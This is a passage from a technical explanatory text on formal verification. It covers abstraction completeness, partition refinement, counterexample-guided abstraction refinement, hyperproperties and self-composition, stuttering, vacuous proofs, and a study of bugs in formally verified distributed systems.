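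Completeness also carries over to repeated computation. We find the reachable states of a system by starting from the initial states and adding successors until nothing changes. If the abstraction is complete for the step that adds successors, the same procedure on descriptions ends with exactly the description of the reachable states. With the counter's original blocks, the concrete procedure ends with {0, 2, 4}, which α describes as {A, C}, but the abstract procedure ends with {A, B, C}. With one block of even numbers and one of odd numbers, the abstract procedure ends with "even", which is also how α describes {0, 2, 4}.

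### From completeness to strong preservation

Francesco Ranzato and Francesco Tapparo, in *Generalized Strong Preservation by Abstract Interpretation*, connect the two kinds of exactness through forward completeness, a mirror image of completeness that requires f(γ(a)) = γ(f♯(a)) for every description a. This means that applying f to a set that some description covers exactly must give another such set. Neither kind of completeness implies the other. Addition of signs is not complete, but it is forward complete, because the sums of a number up to zero and a number from zero upward are exactly the integers. Squaring is complete but not forward complete, since the squares of the numbers from zero upward are 0, 1, 4, 9 and so on, and no sign describes exactly that set.

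The operation that matters for temporal logic takes a set of states and returns their predecessors, the states with at least one step into the set. "Some next state satisfies p" holds at exactly the predecessors of the states where p holds. Ranzato and Tapparo show that, when states in the same block have the same labels, a partition is a bisimulation if and only if it is forward complete for this operation, meaning that the predecessors of any union of blocks also form a union of blocks. The original map of the counter fails this condition because the only predecessor of B is 1, which is only one member of A. Dividing the counter into even and odd numbers meets the condition because the predecessors of the even numbers are the even numbers.

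This also gives another way to prove the theorem about CTL*, at least for formulas built from the labels with "and", "or", "not" and "some next state". The states that carry a given label form a union of blocks, and applying any of the four operations to unions of blocks gives another union of blocks. So the states where such a formula holds also form a union of blocks, which the abstraction can represent exactly.

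### The least refined abstraction that is exact

Every language has a coarsest abstraction that strongly preserves it. To construct it, Ranzato and Tapparo take, for each formula, the set of concrete states where the formula holds, then add all intersections of these sets. The resulting sets are the abstraction's descriptions. Any strongly preserving abstraction must be able to describe at least these sets, so none can be coarser.

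The result need not be a division into blocks. Suppose a language has only "in A", "and", and "every next state satisfies", but not "not". For the counter, "in A" holds at {0, 1, 2}. "Every next state is in A" holds at {0, 4, 5}, and repeating the phrase gives {2, 3, 4} and then {0, 1, 2} again. With the intersections {0}, {2} and {4}, the empty set and the full set, there are eight descriptions. The narrowest description of 1 is {0, 1, 2}, which overlaps with others. Yet every pair of states differs on some formula, so an abstraction made of blocks would need a separate block for each of the six states, and sets of these blocks would give 64 descriptions. Ranzato and Tapparo prove that for languages with "and", the least refined abstraction is a division into blocks exactly when the language also has "not".

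An abstraction that agrees with the concrete system on every fact may not be a transition system. One example is a British traffic light, which goes from red to red-and-yellow, green, yellow and back to red. The first two states are labelled "stop" and the other two "go". The language contains these two labels and the phrase "in two steps, on every run". Every "stop" state leads to "go" in two steps, and every "go" state leads to "stop", so the language distinguishes only two blocks of states. But no transition system on these two blocks gives the right answers. If the blocks simply alternate, two steps from "stop" lead back to "stop". If "stop" also has a step to itself, a run can stay there and never reach "go". Splitting one of the blocks does not help, so the only transition system that works has all four states. Abstract interpretation avoids the problem by treating "in two steps" as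 a single operation that swaps the two blocks, without representing what happens after one step.

### Computing it, and what it costs

For some languages, the coarsest abstraction that agrees with the concrete system on every expressible fact is a partition of the states into blocks. Partition refinement algorithms compute it by grouping states with the same labels, then splitting unstable blocks until every block is stable. Paige and Tarjan devised a well-known algorithm of this kind for bisimulation.

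Suppose the only label on the counter is "x = 3". The algorithm begins with the blocks {3} and {0, 1, 2, 4, 5}. Since 1 is the only state in the larger block that steps to 3, it gets its own block. Then 5 gets its own block too, because it steps to 1. The remaining block, {0, 2, 4}, is stable, so the algorithm stops.

*Generalizing the Paige-Tarjan Algorithm by Abstract Interpretation* extends the method to other languages by replacing the predecessor operation with each language's own operations. One of its cases has "and", "not" and "some run reaches", but no "next". This language cannot distinguish states 1 and 5 of the counter, because both can reach 3 and, without "next", it cannot express that one gets there sooner. The table shows how the coarsest exact division of the six states depends on the labels and the language.

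| Labels | Language | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| None | CTL* | {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5} |
| "Even", "odd" | CTL* | {0, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 5} |
| "x = 3" | "And", "not", "some run reaches" | {0, 2, 4}, {1, 5}, {3} |
| "x = 3" | CTL* | {0, 2, 4}, {1}, {3}, {5} |
| A, B, C | CTL* | {0}, {1}, {2}, {3}, {4}, {5} |

In the last row the exact abstraction is the counter itself. Even when a least refined exact abstraction is guaranteed to exist, it may be no smaller than the concrete system, and for an infinite system it may be infinite. One example is a program that subtracts 1 from x until x reaches zero and then stays there, with the label "x = 0". The property "every run is at zero after seven steps" holds when x starts at 7 but not when it starts at 8. The same argument separates every pair of starting values, so no finite abstraction of this program strongly preserves CTL, and partition refinement would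 never stop splitting.

### How facts change as an abstraction becomes finer

When the exact abstraction is too large, we have to work with a coarser one and perhaps refine it. Universal facts that are true of an abstraction stay true in every refinement, but other facts may switch between true and false more than once. For example, "some run reaches B, or every run visits C again and again" is true of the counter's original abstraction, which has a run from A to B. If we separate all the states except 0 and 2, which stay merged, the fact becomes false, because the abstraction can no longer reach B but can stay in {0, 2} forever and never visit C. Separating 0 from 2 makes the fact true again, because the counter visits 4 in every cycle.

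Piribauer and Zschuppe study such changes with modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. They call a CTL fact necessary at an abstraction if it holds in every refinement, including the abstraction itself, and possible if it holds in at least one. They then ask which laws of necessity and possibility hold for all CTL facts.

The proofs use facts whose truth changes in particular ways as an abstraction is refined. A "pure button" is a fact that some further refinement can always make true and that then stays true. A "pure weak button" also stays true once it is true, but a refinement may make it permanently false. A "switch" is a fact that some refinement of any abstraction makes true and another makes false.

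One system with infinitely many buttons has a start state, a final state, and chains of intermediate states between them. It has infinitely many chains of each length from two upward, so a finite abstraction has to merge most of them. The button for each length is, roughly, the fact that some next state begins a chain of exactly that length. This fact becomes true when a refinement separates one such chain from all chains of other lengths, and it stays true under any later splitting. It contains a claim about every run inside a claim about some step, so a button need not be a universal fact.

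The switches in the same proof use chains that come in infinitely many groups. A switch is on when some group has exactly one separated chain. Separating another chain in that group turns it off, and separating one chain in an untouched group turns it on again. A finite abstraction always leaves some groups untouched, so the switching can continue forever. Checking a switch at a hundred successive levels of detail therefore doesn't show whether it will be on at the next.

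Some inferences remain valid because the concrete system is a refinement of each of its abstractions. If one refinement makes a fact p necessary and another makes q necessary, then the concrete system satisfies both, and we don't need to build a single abstraction that shows both. If every refinement has a further refinement in which p is true, then p is true of the concrete system, because no refinement is finer than the concrete system. If p is a pure button, finding one refinement in which p is true is enough to show that p is true of the concrete system.

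Piribauer and Zschuppe describe their results as negative to some degree. They construct systems for which CTL facts obey only the laws that follow from how refinements are arranged, which are the same laws that arbitrary properties obey. A method that refines step by step therefore cannot rely on any further laws that hold for CTL as a whole. Particular systems and abstractions may obey additional laws. They leave the question of which CTL facts act as pure buttons for future research.

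Fewer laws hold if we have only the abstraction and no fixed concrete system behind it, because different refinements can then settle the same question in opposite ways. In one example, a system repeatedly passes through one of two states, a or b, and one refinement makes a unreachable while another makes b unreachable. The counter's abstraction has the same ambiguity. A counter that adds 2 modulo 6 has the same abstraction, with the same blocks, steps and initial state, whether it starts at 0 or 1. If it starts at 1, its run is 1, 3, 5, so it reaches 3 at the first step, which it never does if it starts at 0.

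## What does a failed check on an abstraction show?

When a universal claim fails on an over-approximation, some abstract run violates it. That run may not correspond to any run of the concrete system, so the failure alone doesn't show whether the claim holds there. For example, a model checker finds that the claim "the counter never reaches 3" fails on the abstraction with blocks A, B and C, and returns the path A, B as evidence. A finite path or infinite run that violates a claim is called a counterexample.

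The model checker would give the same path if the counter started at 1, because the abstraction is the same for both starting values. The path would then be a real error, but when the counter starts at 0 it is a spurious counterexample, a violation in the abstraction that no behaviour of the concrete system matches. We have to check the path against the concrete system to tell the two cases apart.

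### Replaying the path

*Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, presented by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues at a verification conference in 2000, gives a procedure for doing this. The longer journal version, *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (2003), adds the proofs.

The procedure follows the path with a set of concrete states. Let the path's blocks be K₁, K₂, …, Kₙ and let I be the set of initial states. Then

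S₁ = I ∩ K₁ and Sᵢ = successors(Sᵢ₋₁) ∩ Kᵢ.

At each step, the procedure computes every state that can follow a state in Sᵢ and keeps those in the path's next block as Sᵢ₊₁. If some Sᵢ is empty, the counterexample is spurious, because the i-th state of any concrete run along the path would belong to Sᵢ. If Sₙ is not empty, the counterexample is real. Any state in Sₙ has a predecessor in Sₙ₋₁, which has one in Sₙ₋₂, and so on back to an initial state, so we can recover a concrete run by working backwards.

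For the path A, B and the counter that starts at 0, S₁ is {0}. The only successor of 0 is 2, which is not in B, so S₂ is empty. For the counter that starts at 1, S₁ is {1} and S₂ is {3}.

A replay needs only one successor computation for each step of the path, and it covers every concrete path that the abstract one stands for. Clarke and colleagues represent sets of states as Boolean functions instead of listing the states one by one. This often makes a replay feasible on a system too large to search in full.

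Showing that a counterexample is spurious does not prove the claim. Suppose we claim that the counter never reaches C, and the model checker returns the path A, C. This path is spurious, because 0 steps to 2 and not to 4 or 5. But the claim is still false, because the path A, A, C replays as 0, 2, 4.

### The refinement loop

Clarke and colleagues use the replay to drive an automatic loop, which they call counterexample-guided abstraction refinement:

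1. Build an over-approximation of the concrete system.
2. Check the claim on it. If the claim holds, it holds of the concrete system too, by the simulation theorem, and the loop ends.
3. If the claim fails, replay the counterexample. If it is real, report it and end.
4. If it is spurious, split a block so that the abstraction loses the false path.
5. Go back to step 2 with the finer abstraction.

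Learning from false alarms is an older idea than the method of Clarke and colleagues. Robert Kurshan's localization reduction begins with the few parts of a system closest to the claim and lets every other variable take any value at any time. When a counterexample is spurious, the method brings some of those variables back. It includes or omits each variable as a whole, whereas Clarke and colleagues can keep part of the information in a variable and add more in each round.

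They derive the first map from the program's text. Two states go into the same block if every condition in the program, and every basic statement in the claim, has the same truth value in both. One of their examples is a program with two variables, x and y, which can each be 0, 1 or 2. The program tests only whether x = y, x < y and y = 2, so the nine pairs of values form five blocks. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) share a block because all three tests give the same results for both. The loop would also work with a different first map, as long as states in the same block agree on the claim's labels.

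When the tool allows extra abstract steps to save computation, those steps cause additional false alarms. The replay exposes these false alarms too, because it uses only concrete steps.

### Dead-end states and bad states

The point where a replay fails shows which states the map should not have merged. The failure block is the last block that the replay reaches along the path. Clarke and colleagues sort the states in this block into three groups.

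| Group | Definition | Members of A, for the path A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Dead-end states | The replay reaches them, but they have no step into the next block | 0 |
| Bad states | They have a step into the next block, but the replay does not reach them | 1 |
| Irrelevant states | All other members of the block | 2 |

If the abstract steps are exact, there is always a bad state, because the existential rule adds a step between two blocks only when some concrete state can take it. The false alarm comes from putting a dead-end state and a bad state in the same block. Block A is reachable because of state 0 and has a step to B because of state 1, but no single state is both reachable and able to step to B. The remedy is to split the block so that no new block contains both kinds of state. The new block containing the states that the replay reached then has no step onward. Irrelevant states can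 go in either block.

Clarke and colleagues describe bad states as unreachable from the initial states, which is stricter than necessary. A bad state only has to be one that the replay does not reach at that point on the path. The counter may still reach it later, as the next example shows.

### Refining the counter

We start with blocks A, B and C and the claim that the counter never reaches 3. When we split a block, we keep its irrelevant states with the dead-end states. We assume the model checker always returns a shortest path to 3.

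| Blocks | Path to 3 | States in the replay | Dead end | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1, 2}, {3}, {4, 5} | {0, 1, 2}, {3} | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {0, 2}, {1}, {3}, {4, 5} | {0, 2}, {4, 5}, {1}, {3} | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| {0}, {1}, {2}, {3}, {4, 5} | {0}, {2}, {4, 5}, {1}, {3} | 0, 2, 4 | 4 | 5 |
| {0}, {1}, {2}, {3}, {4}, {5} | None | | | |

In the second row, 2 is a bad state even though the counter reaches it one step later. After three splits the claim holds of the abstraction, but that abstraction is the counter itself, so the loop has saved no work.

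Suppose that in the second round the model checker returns a longer path, which stays in {0, 2} for one extra step before moving to {4, 5}, {1} and {3}. Replaying this path visits 0, 2 and 4, then fails in {4, 5}, where 4 is a dead end and 5 is bad. Splitting that block leaves {0, 2}, {1}, {3}, {4} and {5}. From {0, 2} the abstraction can go only to {0, 2} and {4}, and from {4} only back to {0, 2}, so it cannot reach 3. The proof takes two splits and five blocks.

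Any refinement of A, B and C needs at least five blocks for this proof. The blocks that the abstraction can reach must not contain 3, so they also must not contain 1, which steps to 3, or 5, which steps to 1. Therefore 1 needs a block apart from 0 and 2, and 5 needs a block apart from 4. The shortest counterexample thus led to a larger abstraction than a longer one did.

Dividing the numbers into even and odd takes only two blocks and proves more, namely that the counter is never odd. But the loop cannot find this division if it starts from A, B and C, because that map already separates 2 from 4 and the loop can only split blocks, not merge them.

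A coarser start would have helped. If we begin with {3} and one block for everything else, two splits separate out 1 and then 5, leaving four blocks, with {0, 2, 4} still whole. Clarke and colleagues normally group irrelevant states with the bad ones. From the same start, this rule takes three splits and produces five blocks, {0}, {2}, {4}, {1, 5} and {3}. They report good results with the rule in practice, and note that irrelevant states can be assigned in other ways.

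### Spurious infinite runs

Some claims can fail only on an infinite run. "Every run visits C again and again" is true of the counter, but its original abstraction has a run that stays in A forever. A model checker reports such a run as a loop, sometimes with a finite path leading into it. We cannot replay a loop forever, so we need to know how many rounds are enough.

Following an abstract loop until the sets of states repeat can take very many rounds. The loop may stand for several concrete loops of different lengths, and the sets repeat only after a common multiple of those lengths. If the concrete loops take 2, 3, 5 and 7 rounds, for example, the pattern repeats every 210 rounds. The number of rounds can grow exponentially.

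Clarke and colleagues prove that far fewer rounds are enough. Let m be the number of concrete states in the smallest block on the loop. A replay of m + 1 rounds succeeds exactly when the abstract loop corresponds to a real infinite run. A concrete path that completes m + 1 rounds visits the smallest block m + 1 times, so it visits one of the block's m states twice. The part of the path between those two visits is a concrete cycle that the system can repeat forever. Conversely, a real infinite run around the loop includes m + 1 rounds, so the replay succeeds.

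The conference paper gave the bound as m, which is one too low. If the smallest block has a single state, one round visits that state once and doesn't show that the system can return to it.

The loop in A has m = 3, so we replay the path A, A, A, A. The replay reaches {0}, then {2}, and then fails because 2 steps to 4, which is outside A. So 2 is the dead end. The bad state is 0, which has a step to another member of A, but the replay is at 2 by then. We separate 0 from 2 and may put 1 with either. Every abstract run now visits C again and again, so one split proves the claim. The new abstraction still has a path to 3, but the claim is not about 3.

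A spurious loop can also pass through blocks that contain a different, real violation. For instance, the reported loop may go through two blocks, while a state in the first block has a step to itself. So before splitting any blocks, the tool checks the claim on the part of the concrete system that lies in the loop's blocks. This takes a little time when it finds nothing, but it often finds a real counterexample sooner.

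### Why the smallest split is hard to find

If we could cut a block along any line, two pieces would always be enough, one for the dead ends and one for the rest. But the tool can't, because it keeps its maps manageable by storing a separate one for each group of related variables. A block is therefore a grid of values, and a cut between two values of one variable runs through the whole grid. A technical report by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), with the same title as the conference paper, gives an example with two variables, v₁ and v₂.

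| | v₁ = 3 | v₁ = 4 | v₁ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₂ = 7 | bad | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| v₂ = 8 | dead end | irrelevant | bad |
| v₂ = 9 | irrelevant | dead end | dead end |

We may merge two columns, or two rows, if no position has a dead end in one and a bad state in the other. One allowed merge can rule out others that would leave fewer blocks. If we merge columns 3 and 4, the merged column conflicts with column 5 in the row for 8, and every pair of rows conflicts somewhere. This leaves two columns and three rows, or six blocks. If we merge columns 4 and 5 instead, we can also merge rows 7 and 9, which leaves four blocks.

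Finding the coarsest split of this kind is NP-hard, so a fast method for all cases would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Clarke and colleagues show this by translating a network problem that Karp proved equally hard in 1972. The problem is to divide a set of points, some of them joined by lines, into as few groups as possible so that all the points in each group are joined to one another. The translation turns each point into a column and makes two columns compatible exactly when a line joins their points. A set of columns can then merge into one only if all their points are joined to one another.

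The journal version adds that, in general, we cannot expect a fast method even to come close to the smallest size. The irrelevant states cause the difficulty. Without them, a unique coarsest split exists and a fast algorithm finds it. The tool therefore treats irrelevant states as bad, which always gives a correct split but sometimes a larger one than necessary.

Finding the coarsest split in every round would still not guarantee the smallest final abstraction. In the table above, each split of the counter cut one block in two, the least a split can do, yet the loop ended with six blocks when five were enough.

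### Experiments on hardware designs

Clarke and colleagues built the loop into NuSMV, an existing model checker, and compared it with NuSMV plus a standard reduction that removes variables irrelevant to the claim. The conference paper covers five public designs. The journal version drops one, p-queue, and adds three industrial designs from Synopsys. The table gives the improvement from abstraction, calculated from their figures. The memory figures cover only the extra memory used during the check, not the memory needed to build the model.

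| Design | Boolean variables | Times faster | Times less memory during the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| gigamax | 16 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| waterpress | 21 | 1.6 | 39 |
| p-queue | 37 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| guidance | 55 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| PCI bus | 89 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Industrial 1 | 72 | 11 | 4.0 |
| Industrial 2 | 101 | 15 | 3.5 |
| Industrial 3 | 190 | 41 | 6.5 |

The speedups are largest on the industrial designs, where the loop matters most. Both papers say that abstraction needs an order of magnitude less memory during the check, but only waterpress reaches that figure. Building the abstract model took more memory than building the original for six of the eight designs, and for gigamax and p-queue this extra memory exceeded the memory saved during the check.

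The tool's largest test was a multimedia processor from Fujitsu, described in about 61,500 lines of code. Before the test, people removed the units that seemed unimportant for transferring data between the chip's parts, and Fujitsu's engineers then abstracted away the data path by hand. This left about 500 latches (circuit elements that each store one bit) and about 350 variables. Two leading model checkers, NuSMV with the standard reduction and Bwolen Yang's version of SMV, failed on this reduced design. The tool abstracted 144 variables, needed three refinements, and found a bug that nobody had noticed.

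The comparison slightly favours the new tool, because Yang's program ran without the standard reduction. The result also depends on the manual work, since a proof about the reduced design holds for the full chip only if the reduced design over-approximates it. A bug found in the reduced design must be replayed on the chip to check that it is real.

### When the loop ends

For a finite system the loop always ends, because each refinement splits a block into smaller non-empty ones, and this cannot continue once every state has its own block. At that point the abstraction is the same as the concrete system, so the check gives the right answer. The loop may not save any work, since in the worst case it ends with the system that was too large to check.

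The guarantee covers universal facts whose violations are single paths or loops. It does not cover, for example, the earlier claim that after any coin, either every next state is Pepsi or every next state is Coke. Refuting that claim takes two next steps from the same state, one to each drink, and no single run contains both. Clarke and colleagues described an extension to such branching counterexamples as work in progress.

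On an infinite system, the refinement loop may never finish, because each round can remove one false path and leave another. Suppose the counter ranges over all the integers, starts at 0 and adds 2 forever without wrapping round, and the claim is again that it never reaches 3. We begin with the block {3} and a second block for everything else. If we keep irrelevant states with the dead ends, the first split takes out 1, which steps to 3. The next takes out −1, which steps to 1, then −3, and so on without end. If we put irrelevant states with the bad ones instead, the loop splits off 0, 2, 4, 6 and every later even number in turn.

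Yet a finite abstraction proves the claim. Splitting the numbers into even and odd is enough. So is splitting them into {0}, {2}, {3}, "4 or more" and "everything else", because 0 steps to 2, 2 steps to 4, and every number from 4 upward steps to a larger one. The loop runs forever because its splits separate individual numbers and never produce a general statement that covers infinitely many of them.

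When a class of verification problems is undecidable, no automatic method can terminate for every correct program. In *Relative Completeness of Abstraction Refinement for Software Model Checking*, Ball, Podelski and Rajamani therefore compare refinement with an idealised method. This method computes all the states that could lead to an error, and uses an oracle to decide how to generalise whenever the computation might go on forever. No real tool has such an oracle, but they show that a form of refinement succeeds whenever the idealised method does.

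Software tools often define blocks by a list of statements about the program's variables, such as "x ≥ 4", and put two states in the same block when they agree on every statement. Refinement then means adding statements to the list. Jhala and McMillan's *A Practical and Complete Approach to Predicate Refinement* reports that the usual ways of choosing new statements often fail to terminate, even on simple examples. Its own method is guaranteed to find a sufficient list eventually, if one exists. The method draws new statements from a proof that the spurious path is impossible, but accepts only statements from a small finite language, which it gradually enlarges. For the unbounded counter, a language that can only compare x with the numbers from 0 to 4 is large enough. It cannot describe an endless series of single values, so the loop has to use a statement such as "x ≥ 4". This guarantee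 does not cover correct programs that have no sufficient list, and on those the loop may still run forever. Some verifiers for neural networks also use a refinement loop, but their concrete system is a fixed network and their blocks are groups of neurons.

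## How can the transfer fail although the proof about the abstraction is correct?

The refinement loop deals with checks that fail, but a check can also succeed, with a correct proof, while the claim is false of the concrete system. This happens when the conditions of the simulation theorem do not hold. The claim may compare runs, which ACTL* cannot express. The steps of the two systems may not correspond, or the concrete system may stop. The concrete system may also do something that the abstraction leaves out, in which case the abstraction is not an over-approximation.

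### Claims that compare runs

Suppose a system holds a secret bit and outputs one bit. Its specification, which serves as the abstraction, lets the output be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. Under the specification, anyone who sees the output learns nothing about the secret, because either secret could have produced it. An implementation that always outputs the secret satisfies this specification, but anyone who knows how it works can read the secret from its output.

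| Secret | Output | Specification | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Possible | Possible |
| 0 | 1 | Possible | Impossible |
| 1 | 0 | Possible | Impossible |
| 1 | 1 | Possible | Possible |

Every run of the implementation is also a run of the specification, so the specification simulates the implementation, and universal facts such as "the output is always 0 or 1" transfer. But "the output reveals nothing about the secret" is true of the specification and false of the implementation.

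The run with secret 0 and output 0 occurs in both systems. In the specification, it does not reveal the secret, because a run with secret 1 and output 0 is also possible. The implementation has no such run, so the same output reveals the secret. We therefore cannot judge confidentiality by looking at runs one at a time.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) treats a system as a set of runs. A linear-time fact is a set of allowed runs, and a system satisfies it if all its runs belong to that set. A hyperproperty is a set of allowed systems, and so a set of sets of runs. Confidentiality claims are the main examples. Another is "The mean response time over all runs is at most one second", because a slow run is acceptable if enough of the others are fast. "In each run, the mean response time is at most one second" is a linear-time fact.

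Programmers often start from a specification and remove options in stages until they have a program. Computer scientists call each stage a refinement, which here means dropping permitted runs, not splitting abstract states. Dropping runs cannot make a linear-time fact false, but it can break confidentiality. Jeremy Jacob drew attention to this in the late 1980s, and security researchers came to call it the refinement paradox.

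Bill Roscoe, who worked on the problem in the 1990s, did not accept that such a specification was secure to begin with. *A probabilistic approach to information hiding* quotes his remark that it would take "a high order of sophistry" to call a process secure when it may behave as though it were insecure. The example supports him. A transition system has no probabilities, so a modeller who wants a random bit can only write that both values may occur. Clarkson and Schneider note that modellers often do this when they don't know the exact probabilities. But "both values may occur" also permits a choice that depends on the secret. If the specification required a fair coin toss, independent of the secret, an implementation that chose this way would violate it.

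Roscoe, Woodcock and Wulf, in *Non-interference through Determinism*, define security so that removing runs from a secure system cannot make it insecure. Under this definition, a system is secure if its public behaviour is deterministic whatever the secret user does, which leaves no open choice that an implementer could tie to the secret. The specification with the free output bit fails this test even before it is implemented. The definition also rejects some harmless systems, such as one whose visible order of events varies with a scheduler that has no access to secrets.

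Clarkson and Schneider identify the hyperproperties that transfer as exactly the subset-closed ones, which hold of every subset of a set of runs whenever they hold of the whole set. "Any two runs that start with the same public values look the same to a public observer" is subset-closed, because removing runs cannot create a pair that differs. Generalized noninterference requires that for any two runs there is a third, with the secret inputs of one and the public events of the other. Removing that third run can make the claim false, so it fails to transfer for the same reason that existential facts do.

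The abstraction and the concrete system must have exactly the same runs for every hyperproperty to transfer. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018) reaches this conclusion for compilers that must protect a program even when someone links it with hostile code.

### Running copies side by side

Self-composition turns some claims about pairs of runs into claims about single runs. We build a larger system that runs two copies of the original, moving both at every step. Each of its states is a pair of original states, and each of its runs contains two original runs. "If the copies start with the same public values, their public outputs always agree" is then an ordinary universal fact about the larger system, so the simulation theorem covers it. We can prove it of an over-approximation of the larger system and conclude that it holds of the original.

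The implementation that outputs its secret violates the claim, because the pair with secrets 0 and 1 outputs 0 and 1. The specification violates it too, since one copy may output 0 while the other outputs 1. Self-composition therefore cannot rescue the earlier proof. It tests a stronger claim, and the engineer learns that the specification fails this claim before building the implementation.

The abstraction of the pair has to record how the copies are related. Suppose a program reads a public number p and a secret, and outputs p + 1, and both copies receive the same p. If we abstract each copy separately and keep only whether its numbers are even or odd, we can prove that the two outputs have the same parity but not that they are equal. If we instead record whether the copies agree on p and on the output, we can immediately prove that the outputs are equal. Researchers use a similar pairing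 to compare a neural network with a circuit taken from it.

Clarkson and Schneider prove more generally that any k-safety claim about a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety claim about k copies of it. A hyperproperty is k-safety if at most k finite runs can always show a violation. The computation needed to check such a claim can grow quickly, because a system with 10³⁰ states becomes one with 10⁶⁰ when we pair it with itself.

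Weaker confidentiality claims can need many more copies. Suppose a program may leak at most q bits, measured by min-entropy. A deterministic program exceeds this limit only if some public input gives more than 2^q different outputs as the secret varies, so showing a violation takes that many runs. *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (2012) proves that the claim is k-safety for k = ⌊2^q⌋ + 1, which means two copies for no leak, three for one bit and 1,025 for ten bits. If we measure the leak by Shannon entropy instead, no fixed number of copies is enough, even for a constant q.

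Generalized noninterference requires that for any two runs there is a suitable third. It is not k-safety for any k, since no finite set of runs can show that the third is missing. To prove such a claim by abstraction, we need an over-approximation for the two given runs and an under-approximation for the third. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, describes HyperLTL, which extends linear temporal logic with "for every run" and "for some run" so that one formula can compare several runs. Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, extend self-composition to a larger class of claims, including all the security conditions they had seen. They use TLA, a temporal logic whose tools engineers already apply to industrial designs.

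### When one abstract step stands for several concrete steps

Suppose the abstraction is the counter's actual run, which goes from 0 to 2, then to 4, then back to 0. Suppose also that the real machine can only add 1. It works out each result in a scratch register and updates its display every second step, so the display reads 0, 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 0. The abstraction map sends each machine state to the number on the display.

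The claim "after 0, the next value is 2" is true of the abstraction but false of the machine, whose display shows 0 twice before it shows 2. The claim "the value is 0 until it is 2" is true of both when they start at 0. This second claim is stutter-invariant, meaning that repeating a state's label any finite number of times, or deleting such repeats, never changes whether the claim is true. Every linear-time formula without "next" is stutter-invariant, so engineers who expect an abstract step to take several concrete steps leave "next" out of their claims.

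A claim that leaves out "next" can still fail to transfer if the intermediate states are visible. Someone who could read the machine's scratch register would see 1, 3 and 5, so "the machine never holds 3" would also be false. The claim transfers only for an observer who sees just the display.

We also have to repair the simulation, because the machine's first step goes from display 0 to display 0 and no step of the abstraction matches it. If we add a step from each abstract state to itself, the abstraction can stay in one state while the machine's display stays the same. But it can then stay there forever, so "every run visits 4 again and again" becomes false of the abstraction, although it is still true of the machine.

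A fairness assumption excludes the runs that wait forever, so the claim is true of the abstraction again, but it transfers only if the machine satisfies the assumption. This machine does, because its display changes at every second step. To show this in general, engineers look for a quantity that falls with every waiting step and cannot fall forever. Without such an argument, a machine could get stuck between two displayed values and violate the claim, and the proof would not reveal it.

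*Specula* (2026) describes a tool that writes formal models of existing software and checks them automatically. The tool reports a liveness violation when its fairness assumptions allow a run that keeps taking steps without making progress. It found 249 bugs in 48 software systems, but 99.1% of the invariants it generated were safety claims, so it seldom checked whether a system makes progress.

Self-composition also works better for claims that don't depend on how many steps a program stays in the same state. If one copy of a program needs more steps than the other, we can line up their outputs only if the faster copy may wait. The slides *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions TLA* list this insensitivity to stuttering among the conditions for combining self-composition with an existing logic. But the proof then doesn't cover how long a program takes, so a program can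 reveal a secret through its speed and still pass. Clarkson and Schneider point out a related gap in one published definition of confidentiality. It treats two runs as equivalent when one is merely a shorter version of the other, so a program can meet the definition even if it halts for one secret and continues for another.

Sometimes the two systems record different kinds of event, so a claim about one must be translated before it can apply to the other. *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (2019) studies this for compilers, using a relation between the runs of the source program and those of the compiled one. The translation of a safety claim may not be a safety claim. In that case, a compiler correctness proof restricted to safety claims can establish only the strongest safety claim that the translation implies.

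### Claims that hold because nothing happens

A counter that stays at 0 forever never reaches 3, so it satisfies the safety claim we wanted to prove of the working counter. A system with no runs satisfies every claim about all runs, including "every run reaches 4" and "no run reaches 4". Such a system can arise by mistake, for example when one line of a model requires x to start above zero and another requires it to start at zero. It can also arise when only infinite runs count and every run gets stuck.

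The simulation theorem requires every state to have a successor, so a system with at least one initial state has at least one run. "Every run reaches 4" is then false of a counter that halts at 0, as it should be.

The claim "no run reaches 3" is still true of the idle counter, so no condition on the form of the model can make the claim false. The engineer also has to prove a liveness claim, such as "every run visits 4 again and again", and that once more requires fairness.

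Conditional claims can also be vacuously true. "Whenever there is a request, a grant follows" is true of a system that never receives a request. We can guard against this by checking that a request can occur. That is an existential fact, so showing it takes must-steps in the abstraction or a run of the concrete system.

A sample client program for Chapar, a formally verified data store, contained a check that could never fail. The program reads a post and then the photo that belongs to it. If the post exists, the program should check that the photo exists too. Instead it checked again that the post exists, which is always true at that point. Verifying the client therefore proved nothing about the order in which the store delivers updates.

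### When the concrete system is outside the abstraction

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports this fault and fifteen others in Chapar, IronFleet and Verdi, three systems with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi keep copies of the same data consistent on several servers. Fonseca and colleagues read the code and specifications, checked each system for faults they had found in the others, and wrote tests. They also used a fuzzer, a program that disrupts a system's environment, for instance by duplicating network packets or interrupting writes to disk.

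The proofs covered the core of each system. A thin layer of unverified code, the shim layer, connected that core to the network and the disk. Eleven of the sixteen bugs were in this layer or in the libraries and runtime it relied on.

| Where the fault lay | Bugs | Example | False assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 5 | Verdi's server crashes when a client's request arrives in pieces | One read returns a whole request |
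| Disk operations | 3 | Verdi loses data if it crashes while replacing a saved snapshot | The replacement happens all at once |
| Resource limits | 3 | A Verdi server crashes when another server has fallen over 500,000 requests behind | The program has enough stack memory |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet passes verification with its removal of duplicate requests switched off | The specification forbids executing a request twice |
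| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reports success after the prover crashes | A missing error message means a valid proof |

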